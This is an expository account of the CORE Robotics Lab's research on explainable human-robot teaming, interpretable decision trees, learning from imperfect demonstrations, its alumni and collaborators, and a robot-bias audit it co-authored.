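The nurses could judge the robot's advice because they already knew the job. At Georgia Tech, Gombolay and his students asked whether a machine could help its users by showing how it made its decisions. In *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*, Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues (2022) studied this in Minecraft, a video game about gathering materials and building with blocks. An AI teammate collected materials and crafted some parts while a person built a house. Hand-written decision trees controlled the teammate, so the researchers could show people exactly how it chose its actions.

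In the first of two experiments, 48 people watched about ten minutes of play under each of three conditions, stopping every two minutes to answer questions. The conditions were no explanation, a short phrase giving the teammate's current status, and the decision trees with the active branches highlighted. The explanations did not affect how well people knew what was happening on the screen. Both kinds helped them understand the teammate's decisions, and the trees also helped them predict what it would do next.

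Better awareness did not always produce better teamwork. In the second experiment, 30 people with at least 20 hours' experience of Minecraft built the house themselves, once under each condition. The researchers classed 17 of them as "experts" and 13 as "novices", based on how fast they had built it alone. The novices finished faster with the status phrase than with no explanation or with the trees. The experts were slower with explanations than without, and slower still when the display included the teammate's guesses about what they were doing. Paleja and colleagues suggested that, for the experts, the effort of reading the explanations outweighed the benefit, since a cooperative teammate already behaved much as they expected.

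People nevertheless rated the teammate with the decision trees as more intelligent than the one without explanations, and felt closer to it. They also trusted it more when the display left out the guesses about their own actions. The researchers had told them they would play with three different teammates, but all three ran the same program. The explanations had therefore raised people's trust without making the machine more trustworthy, and had slowed the experts down.

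A study that included doctors had similarly mixed results. *Effects of explainable artificial intelligence in neurology decision support* (Gombolay, Silva and colleagues, 2024) compared 81 members of two American neurology societies with 284 people from the general population. Its first author was Grace Gombolay, of the paediatric neurology division at Emory University's medical school, and it appeared in *Annals of Clinical and Translational Neurology*. Participants answered test questions with recommendations from an AI system. The researchers randomly assigned each person to receive one of seven kinds of explanation, such as a decision tree, a probability score or a comparison with similar cases, or no explanation.

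The neurologists found decision trees easier to understand than probability scores, and rated the trees as more explainable than the general public did. The kind of explanation did not predict how well people performed, but dividing 81 neurologists among eight groups leaves about ten in each, so the study could easily have missed real differences between the methods. Performance fell with greater neurological experience. It also fell as perceived explainability rose, which is a reason not to judge an explanation by how much doctors like it.

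### A robot that calls for the ball

In *The Effect of Robot Skill Level and Communication*, Lee, Paleja and colleagues (2023) had people play a version of doubles table tennis with a robot. Either partner could return any ball, and the person had about 0.6 seconds to decide whether to return it or leave it to the robot. A machine fired 30 balls a round: eight to the person's side, eight to the robot's and 14 to an area between them that both could reach. The robot was a fast mechanical arm that had learned its strokes from human demonstrations. A camera system stopped it if any part of the person's body came within its range.

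The researchers varied the robot's skill by mistiming about half of its strokes in some rounds. The good version returned 65% of the balls in the shared area and the poor one 30%. In half the rounds, the robot also called "Mine" or "Got it" as it went for a ball, in a male voice for some participants and a female voice for others. To make people care about the score, the researchers said they would deduct 10 cents for every ball the team missed, though they later paid everyone in full.

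The 42 participants in the analysis trusted the poor version of the robot less than the good one (*p* < 0.001). When the robot did not call out, they also left more of the shared balls to the good version. The calls had no measurable effect on trust, but they made people feel less safe (*p* = 0.009) and lowered the team's score (*p* = 0.037), mainly when the robot was playing badly. Lee and colleagues suspected that people had too little time to take in both a spoken message and the flight of the ball. The call also came just before a sudden movement of the arm, which may have made the robot seem more threatening.

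Georgia Tech described the study differently in a March 2023 news item. It reported that participants distrusted the robot's explanations but trusted them more when they felt the robot shared their goals, and it suggested greater transparency as a remedy. However, the robot gave no explanations beyond its short calls, and the paper contains no result about shared goals. Lee and colleagues advised against spoken announcements like these in fast-paced work.

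Gombolay's own comment in the news item fits the evidence better. He said that people often deploy impressive robots that nobody designed "to engender the appropriate level of trust". Low trust is appropriate for a robot that fails to return 70% of the shared balls.

Participants could also call for the ball, and the robot would then give way. They rarely did, with a median of three calls in 30 balls, and 45% never called. Some pointed out that they could stop the robot just by stepping in to play the shot. Lee and colleagues therefore recommended that fast robots learn to read people's intentions from their movements.

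## The CORE Robotics Lab, its students and its collaborators

When Georgia Tech profiled Gombolay in November 2018, a few months after he arrived, he was funding three students and had one research scientist. An early project with MIT concerned the strategies people use to make decisions in a team. As in the missile-defence game, the difficulty was learning from people with different styles, because, as Gombolay put it, "the average of two different people is not a third good person".

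His example was physiotherapy, where each therapist has a personal way of stretching and massaging patients, and each patient has a different condition. Training a robot from scratch for every pair would take too long, so he wanted robots to share what they had learned and still adapt to the individual.

Gombolay is a Georgia Tech member of AI-CARING, a research institute for AI that supports older people and their carers. In his profile there, he says he wants to "democratize robotic technology" and replace "army-of-consultants approaches", which produce expensive one-off solutions, with robots that learn from their users. He made the same complaint about scheduling software in 2017. Learning from ordinary users is harder than learning from a resource nurse because ordinary users may be bad at the task, bad at teaching, or both. They also can't look inside a neural network to check what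 the robot has learned.

### Decision trees that train like neural networks

Andrew Silva worked on the last of these problems. Apprenticeship scheduling had worked best with decision trees, which people can read, but programmers usually build a tree from a fixed set of examples. In reinforcement learning, the examples change as the policy improves, so programmers tend to use neural networks instead. They train a network by gradient descent, calculating how a small change to each number in it would affect the result and then adjusting each number slightly to improve that result.

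This doesn't work on an ordinary tree. Suppose a node tests whether a pole is leaning by more than 0.5. The answer is the same at 0.51 as at 0.9, and a slight change to the threshold usually has no effect, so there is no slope to follow.

Silva, Killian and colleagues (2019), in *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the yes-or-no test with a gradual one that Alberto Suárez and James Lutsko had proposed in 1999. Sung-Hyun Son of Lincoln Laboratory was a co-author. Each node computes

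μ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(β·x − φ)))

Here x is the list of features, β holds a weight for each feature, φ is the threshold and α sets how sharp the test is. The result, between 0 and 1, is the share of the decision that goes down the "yes" branch, and the rest goes down the "no" branch. Each leaf at the end of a branch holds a probability for every action, and the policy is a weighted mixture of all the leaves. Because the whole calculation varies smoothly, gradient descent can adjust the entire tree at once.

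Suárez and Lutsko had trained such trees on fixed data, whereas Silva and colleagues trained them while the program was acting. To choose a learning method, Silva's team first compared two on a small problem with four states. Q-learning, which estimates the future reward of each action, had five points where training could settle, only one of them correct. Policy-gradient learning, which adjusts the probabilities of the actions directly, had only one such point, very close to the right threshold, so they chose it.

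The trained tree is still hard to read because every node mixes all the features and every leaf influences the output, so Silva and colleagues simplified it after training. At each node, they kept only the feature with the largest weight, divided the threshold by that weight and restored the yes-or-no test. At each leaf, they kept only the most probable action.

A made-up node for balancing a pole on a moving cart shows how simplifying a trained tree can change its decisions. The pole's angle has a weight of 2 and the cart's speed a weight of 0.5, with a threshold of 1 and a sharpness of 1. The "yes" leaf favours pushing right and the "no" leaf pushing left. At an angle of 0.6 and a speed of 0.4, the weighted sum is 1.4 and μ is about 0.6, so the trained tree leans towards "yes". The simplified node tests only whether the angle is above 0.5, and it also gives "yes". At an angle of 0.45 and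 a speed of 0.8, the weighted sum is 1.3 and the trained tree still leans towards "yes" because of the speed. The simplified node ignores speed, so it gives "no" and the cart is pushed left.

Silva and colleagues measured the loss on four simulated tasks: balancing the pole, landing a spacecraft, keeping two drones close to two spreading fires, and fighting a small battle in the video game StarCraft II. Higher scores are better in all four.

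| Policy | Pole | Landing | Wildfire | StarCraft II |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained tree | 500 | 97.9 | −32.0 | 6.6 |
| Neural network | 500 | 87.7 | −86.7 | 6.6 |
| Simplified tree | 499.5 | −88 | −36.4 | 4.2 |
| Ordinary tree fitted afterwards | 66.3 | −280.9 | −67.9 | −3.0 |

The trained trees matched or beat the neural network on every task, but people can't easily read them in that form. Simplifying them hardly lowered their score in pole balancing and lowered it slightly in the wildfire task. In the landing task, the trees had the best score before simplification but scored far below the network afterward, although Silva and colleagues described the simplified trees as competitive there. The method's clearest advantage is over the obvious alternative of fitting an ordinary tree to the decisions of an already trained policy. The simplified trees beat those ordinary trees on all four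 tasks.

The wildfire tree also shows why someone would accept a loss to get a policy people can read. The tree never sends a drone south or east. This works in the simulation because the fires always spread from the south-east to the north-west, but a firefighter reading the tree could see immediately that it would fail if the wind changed. In a neural network, the same flaw could stay hidden until a fire moved the other way.

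Fifteen people then tried to work out by hand what different policies would do in five situations. They were faster with a tree or a list of rules than with a neural network, and rated both as easier to use (*p* < 0.0001), even though the researchers had simplified the network for them. When they saw the full network afterwards, participants consistently said they would have given up. But the policies came from the pole-balancing task, so the study doesn't cover a case where a readable tree performs badly.

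Silva and Gombolay also did the reverse, writing an expert's knowledge into a tree and then improving the tree by reinforcement learning. *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (2024), which cites their work, is about the information lost through simplification.

### Learning from imperfect demonstrations

Letian Chen used inverse reinforcement learning, which Gombolay had rejected for scheduling, to teach robots movements. The usual versions assume that the teacher performs the task almost optimally, which a beginner does not.

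Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2020), in *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression*, got round this with a program that adds random noise to behaviour learned from the demonstration. More noise generally produces a poorer attempt, so the program gets a graded series of attempts without anyone ranking them. It then infers a reward that rises as the noise falls, and trains a policy to outperform the best attempt in the series.

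The inferred rewards correlated with the true ones at about 0.95, compared with about 0.75 for earlier work. A robot that was taught a topspin stroke in table tennis returned the ball 32% faster than the person who taught it, with 40% more topspin. The paper was a finalist for the best paper award at the 2020 Conference on Robot Learning.

Noise is a crude way to imitate bad play. Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2021) pointed out in *Towards Sample-efficient Apprenticeship Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration* that it may do no harm unless it falls at a critical moment, and that it reproduces only some of the ways a task can be done badly. They tried more systematic ways of degrading the behaviour, which recovered the true reward at least as well as noise did.

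In both papers the program has to learn a reward from features of the task, and somebody has to decide what those features are. Chen, Moorman and Gombolay (2024), in *ELEMENTAL*, which they presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025, gave that job to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that takes both text and images. The model receives the simulator's code, a description of the task and pictures of a demonstration, and writes a short program that computes features such as forward speed. The reward is a weighted sum of them:

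R(s) = w₁f₁(s) + w₂f₂(s) + … + wₙfₙ(s)

Inverse reinforcement learning sets the weights on the reward's features. If the robot in the demonstration covers more ground than the learner, the weight on forward movement goes up, and the learner trains with the new reward. GPT-4o then receives the remaining differences between the learner and the demonstration and revises the features.

Chen and colleagues thought that language models were better at naming what matters than at weighing its importance, like the human experts Gombolay described in 2017. About 80% of the feature programs GPT-4o wrote ran without error on the first attempt. In EUREKA, an earlier system in which a language model wrote the entire reward, fewer than half of the programs ran.

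ELEMENTAL did 42.3% better than EUREKA on average over nine simulated robot tasks, and outperformed it on eight of them. Chen and colleagues counted one of the eight, a task with a robotic hand, as a 100% improvement because EUREKA never produced a working program for it. Without that task, the average is about 35%. ELEMENTAL also did better with an unfamiliar goal, scoring 9.30 to EUREKA's 5.62 when the researchers required a simulated four-legged robot to run backwards. However, ELEMENTAL took longer, averaging 168 minutes a task compared with EUREKA's 68.

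Chen and colleagues took five demonstrations for each task from policies they had already trained by reinforcement learning, rather than from people. They found that ELEMENTAL did worse when the demonstrations were poor. The results therefore show that pictures and examples can improve on a written description, but they do not yet show that an untrained person could teach a robot this way.

### MIND MELD and the teacher's habits

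Mariah Schrum studied how people correct robots. A robot that only copies demonstrations tends to drift into situations that no demonstration covered. One remedy, DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), is to let the robot act while a person supplies the right action at every moment, and then retrain it on those corrections. This works well if the corrections are good, but human corrections often aren't, partly because the robot doesn't respond to them. Someone turning a steering wheel that has no effect on the car can't feel that the turn was too late or too sharp.

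MIND MELD (Mutual Information-driven Meta-learning from Demonstration) estimates each person's habits and adjusts that person's corrections to allow for them. Schrum, Erin Hedlund and Gombolay (2021) tested it with 34 people in a driving simulator and reported the results in *Improving Robot-Centric Learning from Demonstration via Personalized Embeddings*, to which Schrum and Hedlund contributed equally. Participants watched 12 recorded drives towards a large orange ball and turned a wheel as they thought the car should go. A route planner calculated the correct steering.

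A neural network learned from these pairs to predict the gap between a person's correction and the right one. Everyone shares the same network, but each person also has an embedding, a short list of numbers learned along with the rest of the network. This addresses Gombolay's physiotherapy problem, because a new teacher only has to complete the recorded drives for the program to find the right numbers, and the network doesn't change.

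On a drive held back from training, MIND MELD improved the corrections by 63%. The embeddings correlated strongly with whether people steered too much or too little (−0.69) and too early or too late (0.70). They were not significantly related to personality, trust in automation or experience of driving and video games. They did differ by gender (*p* = 0.0015), but only about ten of the participants were women, and Schrum and colleagues did not try to explain the difference.

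The 63% refers to the corrections, and Schrum and colleagues had not yet trained a car on them. MIND MELD also needs tasks with a known right answer. That is reasonable for finding the shortest route to a ball, but much less so for massaging a patient, where two therapists may disagree and both be right. A fuller paper on MIND MELD won the best technical paper award at the 2022 Conference on Human-Robot Interaction, the main conference in Gombolay's field.

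### Robot teams, and where the students went

In Silva's wildfire test, each drone decided for itself and could not communicate with the other. Esmaeil Seraj worked on teams whose members have different abilities and have to coordinate. Seraj, Wu and Gombolay (2020) released *FireCommander*, a simulation of a wildfire that spreads among houses, hospitals and power stations. Some robots can find the fire and others can fight it, so neither group can do the job alone. Researchers can use FireCommander to compare methods on a common problem. People can also play it, which makes it a source of demonstrations, as Strike Group Defender was for naval decoys.

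Seraj and Gombolay's paper on controlling drones that monitor wildfires for firefighters was a finalist for the best student paper award at the 2020 American Control Conference. Gombolay's Georgia Tech directory entry lists a best paper award at a 2021 workshop on interaction between agents, and a 2023 best student paper nomination for Nina Moorman's study of how experience affects people's ability to break a task into reusable parts. It also lists work by 23 authors, including Chen, Paleja, Moorman and Seraj, on a robot that plays wheelchair tennis.

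The CORE Robotics Lab lists where eight of its alumni with doctorates went. Five joined carmakers' research groups or companies developing self-driving vehicles: Silva and Pradyumna Tambwekar went to the Toyota Research Institute, Seraj to Ford, Sean Ye to Zoox and Zheyuan Wang to HAOMO.AI. Laura Strickland went to Sandia National Laboratories, and Schrum took a postdoctoral position at the University of California, Berkeley.

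Rohan Paleja joined the technical staff of MIT Lincoln Laboratory, where Gombolay had worked before him. According to a Temple University seminar notice, he is in the laboratory's Artificial Intelligence Group and works on robots that people can understand and that can learn from many kinds of user. The list includes Nakul Gopalan as a former postdoctoral researcher and Erin Hedlund-Botti as a former doctoral student, but gives no destination for either. It still gives Gombolay's title as assistant professor, so it is best read as a record of where people went when they left, and some have probably moved since.

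### Collaborators

AI-CARING is the collaboration closest to the laboratory's stated aim. Gombolay's group is developing ways for a spouse, an adult child or a nurse to program a robot to help an older person at home with tasks such as cooking and cleaning. The group plans to combine language models that can handle images with inverse reinforcement learning, as ELEMENTAL does, and to hold focus groups and prototyping sessions with the people who would use the robots. Gombolay's CAREER grant pays for related research with older adults.

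Gombolay and Aaron Young, a mechanical engineer who works on exoskeletons, have applied machine learning to wearable robots. "Deep Domain Adaptation Eliminates Costly Data Required for Task-Agnostic Wearable Robotic Control", their paper with Keaton Scherpereel and others, was accepted by *Science Robotics* in October 2025. Domain adaptation means adjusting a model trained on one source of data so that it works on another. "Task-agnostic" control is meant to help the wearer without a separate program for each activity. Unlike most of the laboratory's work, this research doesn't involve a person teaching the robot, but it has a similar purpose, which is to avoid collecting expensive new data for every device.

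Marco Zenati's Medical Robotics and Computer Assisted Surgery Lab at Harvard lists Gombolay among its people. Its projects include an AI coach for teamwork in the cardiac operating room, but the lab doesn't say which projects he works on.

### Bias, risk and regulation

Gombolay is listed last among five authors on a much-publicised paper about prejudice in robots. *Robots Enact Malignant Stereotypes* (Hundt, Agnew and colleagues, 2022) names Andrew Hundt, then also at Georgia Tech, as both joint first author and senior author, although the last place usually goes to the head of the laboratory. It does not say what Gombolay contributed.

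The paper audits a robot-arm program that relied on CLIP, an OpenAI model that learned from the internet to match pictures with captions. In a simulation, the researchers put photographs of people's faces on blocks and told the robot, for example, to pack the "doctor block" or the "criminal block" in a box. They ran 62 commands over 1.3 million trials. No photograph shows whether somebody is a criminal, so the right response was to do nothing, which the robot did in only a third of trials.

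The robot also packed some people's blocks more often than others'. Hundt and colleagues wrote that it placed women's faces in 40% of runs and men's in 50%, but those figures are rounded, and their chart shows a gap of about seven percentage points. The widest gap, nearly 12 points, was between Black women and Asian men. With so many trials, even tiny differences are statistically significant, but these gaps are larger than that. When asked for a criminal, the robot chose Black men's blocks about 10% more often than when asked for a person. The audit covered one program and used commands no sensible user would give, but it is still good evidence that a robot can pick up prejudices from a model its designers added only to help it recognise objects.

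Hundt and colleagues wanted researchers to pause, rework or abandon robot-learning methods that lead robots to act out stereotypes until someone could show the methods were "safe, effective, and just". They also suggested ethics reviews at robotics conferences and a licence to practise, as in medicine. This is the strongest position on regulation that Gombolay has put his name to.

His laboratory also uses such models. ELEMENTAL relies on GPT-4o, and Hundt and colleagues' warning covered large language models as well as CLIP. The risk is smaller in ELEMENTAL because GPT-4o writes features that a person can check and doesn't choose the robot's actions. In the paper's impact statement, Chen, Moorman and Gombolay acknowledged that unrepresentative demonstrations could introduce bias and that surveillance or military uses of the method could raise ethical concerns. They called for bias audits,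 ethical guidelines and human oversight. Gombolay has worked on missile defence, and the Office of Naval Research helped to fund Silva's decision trees, so the statement does not reject military work.

Both texts are joint, and Gombolay does not appear to have made any prominent public statement of his own about AI regulation or catastrophic risk from advanced AI.
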